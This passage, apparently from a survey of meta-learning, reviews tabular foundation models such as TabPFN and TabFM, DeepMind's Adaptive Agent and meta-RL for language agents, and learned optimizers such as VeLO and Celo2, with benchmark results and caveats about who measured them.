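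Someone who knows the right prior for a problem can still do better than a general learner. In *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with Gaussian processes from their own software, using default settings for both. They trained on 400 points from standard test functions with ten inputs and little noise. On the Griewank function, a smooth bowl covered in regular ripples, the Gaussian process had a typical error of 0.7% of the output's standard deviation, against 10% for TabPFN. The Gaussian process's built-in assumptions about smoothness suited this function but were a poor fit for the Rosenbrock function, a long curved valley, where its error was 34% against TabPFN's 10.5%.

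Some learned procedures unintentionally fail on certain kinds of patterns. Neuralk-AI built tables in which the label depends on whether the number of ones in eight columns is odd or even, with 5% of the labels flipped. A perfect learner would be right 95.4% of the time. Neuralk-AI's two models and one from Xiaomi reached this score, and Google's TabFM came close with 93.8%. The other six models were right between 51% and 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Neuralk-AI designed the test itself and did not include TabPFN or tree-based methods.

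### Results, and who measured them

The first TabPFN handled only small, clean tables of numbers. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the company that now develops the models, gives the largest tables each version supports:

| Version | Rows | Columns | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 (January 2025) | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 (November 2025) | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
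| TabPFN-3 (May 2026) | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53–58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 (September 2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

Changes to the architecture made this growth possible. TabPFN v2 treats every cell as a separate position in the transformer's input, which takes a lot of computation for long tables. Newer tabular models first condense each row into one list of numbers and then compare these lists.

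*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in *Nature* by Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), presented TabPFN v2. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3*, v2 was the first model of its kind to beat tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. Several of the 2025 paper's authors belong to Prior Labs, which sells access to later versions of the model.

Most later comparisons use TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets. The task is to predict a category in 38 of them and a number in the other 13. TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating based on pairwise wins, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. In Prior Labs' own tests, one forward pass of TabPFN-3 beat every other model on TabArena, including tuned ones. On tables with up to a million rows and 200 columns, it also beat gradient-boosted trees tuned for eight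 hours.

In June 2026, Google announced TabFM, which has about 400 million weights and was trained only on synthetic tables from causal models. In Google's own comparison, Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026), in *TabFM*, rated it 127 points above TabPFN-3 at predicting categories and 189 points above it at predicting numbers. In the same test, AutoGluon, a system that trains and combines many conventional models, was slightly ahead of TabPFN-3 on categories and slightly behind it on numbers. Prior Labs then released TabPFN-3.5, which in the company's own tests scored 84 points above TabFM and took a tenth of the time.

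Seldon followed in November 2026. Neuralk-AI, which sells access to the strongest version, reports that the main Seldon model ranked fourth among 109 entries on TabArena's official leaderboard as of November 16, 94 points behind LimiX-2. It won more than half of its comparisons with TabPFN-3.5 and with TabFM. Seldon-Mini ranked seventh with 27 million weights, an eighth as many as the main model. The uncertainty ranges of the top four entries overlap, so their exact order is unreliable.

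The official leaderboard is a better source than a company's own test, but it isn't fully independent either. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) disclose that two of TabArena's four maintainers work at Prior Labs. Still, competing companies agree on the main result, which is that networks that never train on the table in question now lead this benchmark, ahead of tuned trees. In medicine, however, the 2026 study *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found no clear winner.

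Prediction also takes a relatively large amount of computation. A PFN has to process the labelled rows first, whereas fitted trees can predict without the data they learned from. The computation for this step grows with the square of the number of labelled rows in long tables. Prior Labs reduces the computation for repeated predictions by storing intermediate results.

### When new rows differ from the labelled ones

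TabArena holds back random rows for testing, so the labelled rows and the test rows come from the same source. The usual prior also uses one process to generate both kinds of row in each synthetic table. But a hospital may want predictions for patients unlike those in its records, or a bank may want to use last year's transactions to detect next year's fraud.

Purucker and colleagues compared 11 models on 142 datasets, some of which require predictions for later dates or for groups missing from the labelled rows, such as a new hospital. Pretrained tabular models were clearly better than conventional ones on half of the datasets and matched the best conventional model on another fifth. Tuned conventional models did better on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on tables with new groups. The pretrained models also seemed weaker on predictions for later dates, but mostly because those tables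 tended to be large. Several of the researchers develop TabPFN or its competitor TabICL, so their unfavourable results are more credible than their favourable ones.

Prior Labs responded by changing the prior to include synthetic tables in which the test rows belong to a different group from the labelled ones. In the company's tests, the new version, TabPFN-3.5, matched the best conventional methods on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows. Tuned neural networks still led when larger tables were included. The company made other changes at the same time, so the tests don't show how much of the improvement came from the new prior.

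Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), who have no declared role in developing these models, ran a smaller test in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*. They gave nine models labelled rows from one population and tested them on another. One task was to predict whether Americans in the South vote, using data from the rest of the country. Another was to predict lead poisoning in children at one level of household poverty, using data from children at another. Accuracy fell for every model they tested, by 0.003 to 0.060 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drop was largest for lead poisoning.

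The study included no conventional methods, so it can't show whether such changes harm pretrained models more than trees. Its comparison of real and synthetic training data is also unreliable, because it lists TabPFN and TabFM among the models trained on real tables. Prior Labs says it trained TabPFN-2.6 only on synthetic tasks, and the TabPFN-3 and TabFM developers report the same about theirs.

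A network can fail in this way without any visible sign. In their November study *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to priors that draw labelled and new rows from the same process. They also tested an earlier version of TabPFN whose prior includes causal models that change over time. Every change in the data that had seriously harmed accuracy before still did, and on three datasets the adapted model did worse. Two of these, CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, come from photographs, which may be far from anything the new prior covers.

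Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose a warning system. It briefly fine-tunes the last part of the network to contradict its own predictions on a new batch of rows, while keeping its answers correct on a few known rows. These two aims conflict if the new rows resemble the known ones. Otherwise, the network can satisfy both fairly easily, which triggers an alarm. In their tests on 14 datasets, the system detected harmful changes at least as well as 15 alternatives. Their proof that it works applies only to very large changes.

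### What the network learns and what people still design

TabPFN's outer loop, unlike MAML's, learns the whole procedure that turns labelled rows into predictions. It is never trained on the real tables used to test it, yet it competes with methods that specialists refined over decades. It therefore meets a demanding standard for software that gets better at learning, at least for tables that resemble its prior.

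People still write the program that generates the tables and choose the architecture and the loss. Much of the expertise that once went into fitting models now goes into writing this program. When a benchmark reveals a weakness, such as poor predictions on grouped data, people decide how to change the prior and then train a new network. Prior Labs attributes the gains of TabPFN-3.5 to a revised prior, a larger network, a new way of encoding cells and joint training on categories and numbers, all of which its staff designed.

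Kong and colleagues automated data preparation in a variant called TabFM-Auto. The language model Gemini 3.8 Flash writes a program that prepares each dataset for TabFM, tests the program on the labelled rows, and revises it for up to six hours or 96 attempts. For a dataset on aircraft noise, the program added quantities that engineers use to describe airflow. TabFM-Auto did better than TabFM alone on 41 of the 51 TabArena datasets. TabFM's weights did not change, and the search for a program started from scratch for each dataset.

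Kong and colleagues suggest using these programs in future pretraining, so the network could learn to construct such quantities itself. This would let the results of one round improve the next. So far, improvements to TabPFN and TabFM have made them better at predicting labels, but the models don't design better priors or train their successors.

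## DeepMind's Adaptive Agent: learning new tasks by trial and error

TabPFN gets its labelled rows from the user, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to produce its own data, so it must learn what to try as well as what to conclude from the results. Meta-reinforcement learning teaches both by giving the agent several attempts at each of many tasks and training it to maximise its total reward across those attempts. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), presented in 2023, used this method on a large scale. It learned unfamiliar tasks in a simulated 3D world within minutes, about as fast as human players, while its weights stayed fixed.

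### Rewarding several attempts at one task

Two groups published the basic method in November 2016. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained recurrent networks that receive their previous action and its reward as input at every step. The network's memory lasts through all the attempts at one task and starts empty for the next task. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to maximize

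$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim p}\left[\,\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t} r_{n,t}\right],$$

where $p$ is the task distribution, $M$ is one task, $N$ is the number of attempts and $r_{n,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of attempt $n$. (The formula leaves out discounting.) This is the outer loop. The inner loop consists of changes in the network's memory, as in Hochreiter's LSTM of 2001, except that the network now sees rewards instead of correct answers.

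Suppose an agent has ten presses in each task and two buttons to choose from. One button, picked at random for each task, always gives a reward of 1, and the other always gives 0. If the agent always presses the same button, it earns 5 on average, because it has the right button in half the tasks. If it tries one button and switches after getting 0, it earns 0.5 on average from the first press and 9 from the rest, for a total of 9.5. Early in training, the network sometimes switches after a zero by accident. These runs collect more reward, so the outer loop makes switching after a zero more likely. After training, the weights no longer change, and only the memory records which button gives the reward.

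Exploring can also reduce the immediate reward. Suppose a third button always gives a reward of 0.6. With a single press, this safe button is the best choice, because each of the others gives only 0.5 on average. Over ten presses, the safe button gives a total of 6, while exploring still gives 9.5 on average. An agent trained to maximize its total reward over all ten presses therefore learns to give up an average of 0.1 on the first press to get more from the other nine.

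Wang and colleagues tested this by giving an agent five pulls on a machine with 11 levers. One of the first ten levers paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh never paid more than 1, but the exact amount revealed which lever paid 5. The trained agent pulled the eleventh lever first and then the one that paid 5 four times, which earns 20.55 on average. Trying the ten levers in turn until one pays 5 would earn 11 on average.

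The researchers also built a task similar to Harlow's 1949 experiments, in which monkeys chose between two objects, one of which always hid food. The agent saw two photographs, and it gained a point whenever it chose one of them and lost a point whenever it chose the other. With photographs it had never seen, the trained agent chose correctly from the second round onwards. But even with the best hyperparameters, only 43% of training runs produced an agent this good.

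Duan and colleagues compared their network with algorithms that experts had designed for choosing between levers with unknown odds. With 5 levers and 10 pulls, the network earned 6.7 on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method based on the theoretical optimum. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. A network of the same design matched the Gittins index after being trained to imitate it, so the network could evidently carry out the better procedure, but the outer loop had not produced it.

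What the agent learns also depends on the distribution of tasks it trains on. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on pairs of levers whose chances of giving a reward always added up to 100%, so that each lever gave information about the other. These agents did better than an agent trained on unrelated levers when tested on such pairs, but worse when tested on unrelated levers.

### XLand

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) applied the same principle to a much broader range of tasks. They extended XLand, a simulated environment introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). A task in XLand combines a game, a world with its own terrain and sometimes other players.

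The 2023 version adds rules that create and destroy objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple pyramid when they come close. The agent often cannot see the rules and has to discover them. In one test task, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, while another destroys objects the agent needs. A wrong move can ruin an attempt, but the next attempt starts with all the objects back in place, and the agent can remember what happened.

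XLand allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks. Bauer and colleagues sampled a pool of 25 billion by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and during training AdA had between one and six attempts at a task. It receives small images of the world from its own viewpoint.

AdA's memory is a transformer that can draw on about 1,800 earlier steps. At 7.5 steps per second, that is four minutes, or six attempts of the maximum length. The single-player version has 353 million weights, 169 million of them in the transformer. Training took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPUv3 chips, including a week to train a smaller agent that served as AdA's teacher, and AdA was still improving when it ended.

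### Choosing tasks at the edge of ability

Most random XLand tasks are too hard or too easy to be useful for training. If an agent scores zero whatever it does, the outer loop has no differences in reward to learn from. Bauer and colleagues therefore tested two automatic curricula, which select training tasks based on what the agent can currently do.

No-op filtering runs the agent ten times on a candidate task. The task qualifies if the agent does well in at most five runs, its scores vary, and they differ from those of a policy that does nothing. Prioritized level replay instead keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks that seem to offer the most room for improvement, estimated from errors in the agent's predictions of future reward. It counts only errors in the last attempt, because errors are normal while the agent is still exploring. A new task replaces the one with the lowest estimate in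 the archive if its own estimate is higher.

Both curricula did much better than random sampling. Prioritized level replay did best, particularly when the agent had many attempts. The selected tasks became more complex as AdA improved, although neither method selects for complexity. People still chose the selection criteria, but Hoppmann and Scholz point out that a system could meta-learn these too, using a teacher network that learns to design a curriculum for any student.

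### Learning from a smaller agent

Large networks were hard to train from scratch in XLand. On a mix of one-player and two-player tasks, a network with 265 million transformer weights did much worse than one with 23 million. Bauer and colleagues solved this with distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. For the first four billion steps, the new agent chose its own actions, but its loss also included a penalty for departing from the action probabilities of a trained 23-million-weight agent. With distillation, the larger network clearly outperformed the smaller one.

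Distillation helped even when teacher and student were the same size and the comparison counted the teacher's training. Bauer and colleagues suspect that networks form poor features early in training and that a fresh student avoids them. A third generation, which learned from the second, improved again, but by less. Each generation gave the next a better start but didn't change the training method, so this was not recursive self-improvement.

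### AdA and human players

To compare the agent with people, Bauer and colleagues designed 30 tasks by hand and collected scores from 100 players, who had first practised on 23 other tasks. People cannot clear their memory between runs, so each player did each task in only one run, with a set number of attempts between one and eight.

AdA and the human players both improved with more attempts. AdA's scores rose at least as steeply, especially over the first few attempts. Players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is better evidence of how fast they learned than of how skilled they were. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. One requires using an object as a tool to push two others together, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand. AdA solved a task that the people did not, which requires careful handling of eight objects on a high plateau.

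AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 automatically generated tasks from outside the training set. Its score on the first attempt matched that of an agent trained only on single attempts.

### What the results depended on

The type of memory made a large difference. An ordinary recurrent network, the kind that RL² used, could not adapt to these tasks. Adding attention to it recovered most of the transformer's advantage. Bauer and colleagues also varied the scale of the system:

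| What they varied | Range | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the transformer | 6 million to 265 million | Higher scores, especially after several attempts |
| Length of memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, especially after several attempts |
| Number of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | Higher scores with more tasks, especially for the larger of two networks |

The variety of the training tasks mattered as well as their number. When all the tasks took place in one empty room, networks with more than 42 million transformer weights did worse than smaller ones. When the tasks were spread across thousands of different worlds, performance kept improving with network size up to 75 million weights, the largest size in that test.

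Bauer and colleagues compared network sizes after the same number of training steps, although each step takes more computation in a larger network. With equal computation, the best network had about 57 million transformer weights. This may be partly because the software ran large networks inefficiently when choosing actions. When the researchers counted only the computation for updating the weights, larger networks still did better.

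### Language agents that explore across attempts

A pretrained language model already has a great deal of knowledge that AdA had to acquire in XLand, and its prompt can serve as the memory. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, used this in a method called LaMer. They gave a model with four billion weights up to three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt along with a record of the earlier ones. In training, an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ receives the credit

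$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)} .$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from that step to the end of the attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the reward for a whole later attempt $m$, and $\gamma$, usually 0.6, makes later attempts count for less. Suppose there are two attempts, success gives a reward of 1, and an action in the first attempt reveals something that raises the chance of success in the second from 30% to 80%. If the first attempt fails, ordinary reinforcement learning gives the action no credit. With the formula, the improvement adds $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ to the action's expected credit.

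The table compares LaMer with the best of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Webshop simulates online shopping.

| Task | Success on first attempt: ordinary | LaMer | Success within three attempts: ordinary | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

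On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse at first and much better by the third attempt, as expected from an agent that gives up some early reward for information. Both methods used the same number of attempts for each update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because it has to run the attempts one after another. Keeping only the reflections in the prompt, without the full record, raised success on MineSweeper to 80.5%, perhaps because the reflections are shorter and more focused.

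Jiang and colleagues also trained on four kinds of household task in a text-based simulation and tested on two others. LaMer succeeded at 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. For tasks that involved placing two objects, the success rates were 50.2% for LaMer and 36.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The test tasks were new, but they came from the same simulated household as the training tasks.

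Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, used test tasks that were less like the training tasks. They trained a model with eight billion weights on five games, including Wordle and blackjack, and tested it on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. By the third attempt it solved 55% of the mazes and 59% of the Mastermind games. The same model solved 45% and 21% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the five games, and 22% and 27% without either kind of training. Mastermind and Wordle both involve working out a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses, so the smaller gain on mazes is better evidence of general learning. Larger models benefited more, mainly on later attempts, and a version with 14 billion weights matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

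*MAGE* (2026) extends the approach to games against a pool of opponents. It bases the reward on the final game of a series, so the model can use the earlier ones to learn how its opponent plays.

### Where adaptation stops

When trained on up to six attempts per task, AdA stopped improving after 13 attempts. Training on up to 24 attempts, with a memory four times as long, let it keep improving in runs of over 30 minutes. A longer memory alone did not help, because the agent had not learned to use it. Lin and colleagues ran into a similar limit because their models could take in only 32,768 tokens, enough for three attempts. *METTA* (2026) gives agents one memory for events within an attempt and another for what they learn across attempts, but both still serve a single task.

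AdA's weights change only during training, and its memory is cleared at the end of each task, so once trained it doesn't get better at learning from one task to the next. People designed the reinforcement learning rule used to train it, whereas DiscoRL learns such a rule.

Unlike the agent with the 11 levers, AdA also showed no sign of giving up early reward to gain information. Its input included the number of attempts remaining, but its first-attempt score was the same whether it had one attempt or eight. Giving up early reward may not increase total reward in XLand, or the training may have discouraged it, since rewards in every attempt counted and later ones counted for less.

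DeepMind tested AdA only in XLand. Even there, AdA could not solve the task with the pushing tool after watching a person solve it. AdA's results are hard to compare with those of other systems because, as Hoppmann and Scholz note, papers in this field use different benchmarks and measures. *Vintix II* (2026) describes an earlier agent that trained on many kinds of control problem and adapted well to its training tasks but poorly to new ones. The paper's own agent did substantially better on new tasks.

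*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a broader test for language models, a benchmark of unfamiliar games with no instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *Schema* (2026) explains that the score depends on the square of the ratio of a first-time human player's actions to the agent's, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets a quarter of the credit for a level. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) found that the 25 public games cannot distinguish intelligent exploration from simple rules of thumb. However, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, keeps other games private for its own tests.

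Agents built on language models are quickly approaching human performance on interactive benchmarks of this kind, according to *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026). The scores do not show how much of this ability comes from training across several attempts, as in LaMer, and how much comes from pretraining or better reasoning.

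## Learned optimizers, from VeLO to Celo2

A learned optimizer is a small neural network that computes another network's weight updates during training, replacing a hand-designed rule such as Adam. MAML's outer loop finds good starting weights but leaves gradient descent unchanged, and AdA adapts without changing its weights. With a learned optimizer, the outer loop learns the update rule itself, so one good optimizer could in principle speed up the training of almost any network.

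In 2022 Google researchers used about 4,000 TPU-months (months of computing on one of Google's machine learning chips) to meta-train an optimizer called VeLO. Celo2, which researchers in Montreal presented in February 2026, took 4.5 GPU-hours to meta-train and works better than VeLO on large models, though its users have to tune the step size by hand.

### How a network can replace Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight $\theta$, one of its gradient $g$ and one of the gradient's square. Leaving out small corrections, each step computes

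$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g,\qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2,\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $m$ is the momentum. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.001 at every step. Both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ approach 0.001, so the weight moves by the full $\eta$ each time. Another weight has a gradient that alternates between 1 and −1. Its $m$ settles at about ±0.05 while $\sqrt{v}$ is close to 1, so it moves by only a twentieth of $\eta$, even though its gradient is a thousand times larger. Adam therefore takes large steps where the gradient is consistent and small ones where it keeps changing sign.

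A learned optimizer keeps averages of this kind but replaces the fraction $m/\sqrt{v}$ with the output of a network. VeLO and Celo2 build on the same basic design, which Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, explain in detail. For each weight, the network receives the weight's current value, its gradient, and three momentum averages that cover roughly the last 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. It also receives a running average of the squared gradient, along with averages of the squared gradients in the same row and column of the weight matrix. The original version has fewer than 200 parameters. It outputs a direction $d$ and a magnitude $s$, and the weight changes by

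$$\Delta\theta = -0.001\, d\, e^{0.001\, s}.$$

The same small network updates every weight, so it can train networks of any size. Its parameters are the meta-parameters $\omega$. With these inputs it could act much like Adam, or do something Adam can't, such as reacting when the short and long averages differ. But people can't easily tell what rule it has learned. Program search, which produced the optimizer Lion, looks for a short formula instead.

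### Learning from training runs

*Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil et al., 2016) started the current line of research on learned optimizers. Its optimizer was an LSTM with two layers of 20 units. The LSTM's only input was the gradient, but it had a separate memory for each weight, so it could learn what to remember about earlier gradients.

To score an optimizer, the outer loop has to let it train something. Such a training run is an unroll. If the optimizer's output at step $t$ is $u_t$, and $\ell$ is the loss of the network in training, the score after $T$ steps is

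$$L(\omega) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + u_t(\omega).$$

Counting the loss at every step, instead of only at the end, gives the outer loop information from the whole run. Andrychowicz and colleagues computed the gradient of $L$ by working backwards through the unroll, then used Adam to adjust $\omega$. They left out second derivatives, as FOMAML does.

Each run lasted 100 steps, and the gradients covered 20 steps at a time. On handwritten digits, the learned optimizer trained a network with 20 hidden units clearly faster than Adam and several other hand-designed optimizers with tuned learning rates. It kept its lead when the run continued to 200 steps, and when the network had 40 hidden units or a second layer. But it failed when the researchers changed the network's activation function (the function each unit applies to its input) from the sigmoid to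 the ReLU, which many modern networks use.

### Why long unrolls are difficult

Training a useful network takes thousands of steps, and neither short nor long unrolls give the outer loop a reliable gradient. The loss $5a^2+\tfrac12 b^2$, with weights $a$ and $b$, shows why. Plain gradient descent starts at $a=b=1$, and its step size $\eta$ is the only meta-parameter. Each step multiplies $a$ by $1-10\eta$ and $b$ by $1-\eta$.

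| Step size | Loss after 1 step | Loss after 20 steps | Loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.0074 | almost 0 |
| 0.18 | 3.54 | 0.0008 | almost 0 |
| 0.21 | 6.36 | 226 | 950 million |

An outer loop with one-step unrolls would select 0.10, although 0.18 gives a loss about nine times smaller after 20 steps. This is truncation bias, in which the outer loop favors settings that work best over a short stretch but not over the full run.

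A 100-step unroll removes this bias but creates a cliff in the meta-loss near a step size of 0.20, where $a$ starts to grow at each step instead of shrinking. The gradient with respect to the step size is about 1.7 trillion at 0.21 and practically zero at 0.18. Neither gradient is much help in deciding how far to move. In a real network, the curvature keeps changing during training, and a tiny change in $\omega$ can change the whole course of training, so the meta-loss is full of such cliffs.

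Evolution strategies (ES) avoid differentiating through the unroll. The program draws random noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, does one run with $\omega+\varepsilon$ and another with $\omega-\varepsilon$, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma^2}\,\bigl[L(\omega+\varepsilon)-L(\omega-\varepsilon)\bigr].$$

The average of $\hat g$ over many draws estimates the gradient of a smoothed meta-loss, in which the value at each point is the average over its neighbourhood. This smoothing largely removes narrow cliffs and bumps. But every estimate requires complete training runs, and a long run yields only one update of $\omega$.

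Persistent evolution strategies (PES) updates $\omega$ after each short segment of a run, typically 50 steps, and then continues from the weights at the end of that segment. The weights at the start of the tenth segment depend on the noise in the nine segments before it. PES therefore multiplies the loss of each segment by the sum of the noise since the run began, which removes the truncation bias. A 2,000-step run gives 40 updates instead of one, although the individual estimates vary more.

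Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, used ES until progress stopped and then switched to PES. They meta-trained on about 6,000 small tasks and found that adding tasks greatly improved results on new ones. Their optimizer did slightly better on average than Adam with its learning rate tuned for each task. Nobody programmed it to favour small weights, but on a simple loss with a line of equally good solutions, it drifted towards the one with the smallest weights, while Adam went to the nearest one.

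The loss that the outer loop minimizes also matters. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) describes an optimizer meta-trained for low training loss. It reduced that loss faster than existing methods, but the networks it trained did poorly on test data. A version meta-trained on validation loss did well on test data.

### VeLO

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) gives each weight matrix an LSTM with 512 units, which takes as input the current loss, the fraction of training completed and summaries of the matrix. The LSTM sets the parameters of a tiny network that updates the individual weights. Most of the computation happens once per matrix instead of once per weight, so a large LSTM adds relatively little overhead.

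A program generated the meta-training tasks by combining network types, datasets, loss functions and sizes. The outer loop used ES on full-length runs and scored each run only by its final training loss. Meta-training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 chips. Moudgil and colleagues put the total at around ten times the computation used to train GPT-3.

Users give VeLO one number, the planned number of training steps. VeLO uses it to set its own schedule, in which the step size warms up and later declines, and the loss drops sharply just before the end. Metz and colleagues tested it on 83 small tasks and counted how many steps Adam, with a tuned learning rate, needed to reach the same loss. VeLO was faster on all of them, more than 4 times faster on about half and more than 16 times faster on 14%. It also usually beat NAdamW, a relative of Adam, after NAdamW was tuned by trying 1,000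 settings per task.

The same paper reports where VeLO fails. It fell behind hand-designed optimizers on models with more than about 500 million weights and was unstable on a language model with 8 billion. It became unreliable in runs of more than 200,000 steps. In reinforcement learning, a simulated four-legged robot walked less well when trained with VeLO than with Adam, and when VeLO was used with another training method, the robot learned only to stand still. All of these tasks were very different from the ones in meta-training.

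### The 2023 re-evaluation

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark: predicting clicks on advertisements (Criteo), reconstructing MRI scans (FastMRI), classifying photographs (ImageNet) and predicting properties of molecules (OGBG). They compared it with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings. The table scores some of the optimizers on how fast they reached a target loss or accuracy, with a score of 1 for an optimizer that is fastest on every task.

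| Optimizer | Training target, by time | Training target, by steps | Validation target, by time | Validation target, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, set for 75% of the steps | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

VeLO was meta-trained to reduce training loss, but it did this far more slowly than untuned Adam. It did better on validation data. Rezk and colleagues suggest this is partly because stopping early helps on several of the tasks, which gives an advantage to an optimizer that fits the training data less closely.

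They also found that users have to tune the planned number of steps. VeLO reached the training target on Criteo in time only when set for 75% of the steps, and on OGBG only when set for 100%.

Four tasks are a small sample, and the two evaluations disagree on individual tasks. VeLO originally matched or beat tuned Adam on every one of six MLCommons tasks except OGBG, but in the re-evaluation OGBG was the only task on which it reached the lowest training loss. Results evidently depend heavily on how the competing optimizers are set up. Still, a general fourfold speed-up should have been visible on tasks like these, and the re-evaluation didn't find one.

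Rezk and colleagues' larger objection is to the compute that meta-training requires. Meta-training already produces good solutions to its own tasks, so the compute is justified only if the optimizer helps with new ones. An optimizer that is fast on familiar problems but ordinary on unfamiliar ones does little to justify it, however high its average score on a benchmark that resembles its training tasks.

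### Celo2, step by step

Celo2 learns less than VeLO. It has no LSTM, no schedule and no knowledge of how long the run will last. For each weight matrix, a training step with Celo2 goes as follows:

1. Update the running averages of the gradient and its square.
2. Rescale each input by its root mean square (RMS), a measure of typical size, so that the network receives similar numbers whatever the task.
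3. Run a network with two layers of eight units on every weight, which gives one number per weight.
4. Orthogonalize the resulting matrix, which makes its effect about equally strong in all directions.
5. Divide by the RMS of the result, so that the typical change has size 1.
6. Multiply by the step size and subtract the result from the weights, along with a small weight decay.

Step 4 comes from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024. If an update is 100 times stronger in one direction than in another, orthogonalizing makes the two roughly equal, so the model being trained still learns directions that rarely appear in the gradients. AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, updates biases and some other parameters, which don't go through the network.

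Step 5 is the main new idea. Suppose the network outputs 0.003 and −0.004 for two weights. Their RMS is about 0.0035, and dividing by it gives 0.85 and −1.13. At a step size of 0.0002, the weights then change by about 0.00017 and 0.00023. Outputs a thousand times larger would produce the same changes, so the network can learn only the relative sizes and signs of the changes. The user sets their overall size, which varies most from one task to another, typically by trying seven step sizes and adding a standard schedule.

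The outer loop used PES with 50-step segments, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. It had only four tasks: classifying digits, clothing, house numbers and small photographs, all shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. To add variety, the program multiplied each network's starting weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000. This mattered more than normalizing the output. On a language model with 30 million weights, a simplified Celo2 reached a loss of 3.81, compared with 4.42 without the random factors and 3.96 without the normalization.

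### Results against AdamW, VeLO and Muon

In the largest test, Celo2 stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the networks in meta-training, and reached a lower loss than tuned AdamW or VeLO. On ImageNet, it trained an image transformer for 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any run in meta-training. It again beat both, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. In reinforcement learning on three Atari games, it matched tuned AdamW, while VeLO stalled at much lower scores.

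Muon is a harder competitor, and Moudgil and colleagues compared Celo2 with it only on a language model with 124 million weights. Celo2's final loss was 3.3679 and Muon's was 3.3564. When Celo2 borrowed a scaling factor from the version of Muon in the test, its loss fell to 3.3559, which is 0.0005 below Muon's. With that change, the two optimizers differ only in that Muon orthogonalizes ordinary momentum and Celo2 orthogonalizes the output of its learned network. The learned network therefore improved the result by almost nothing in this comparison, and much of Celo2's lead over AdamW may come from orthogonalization, which people designed.

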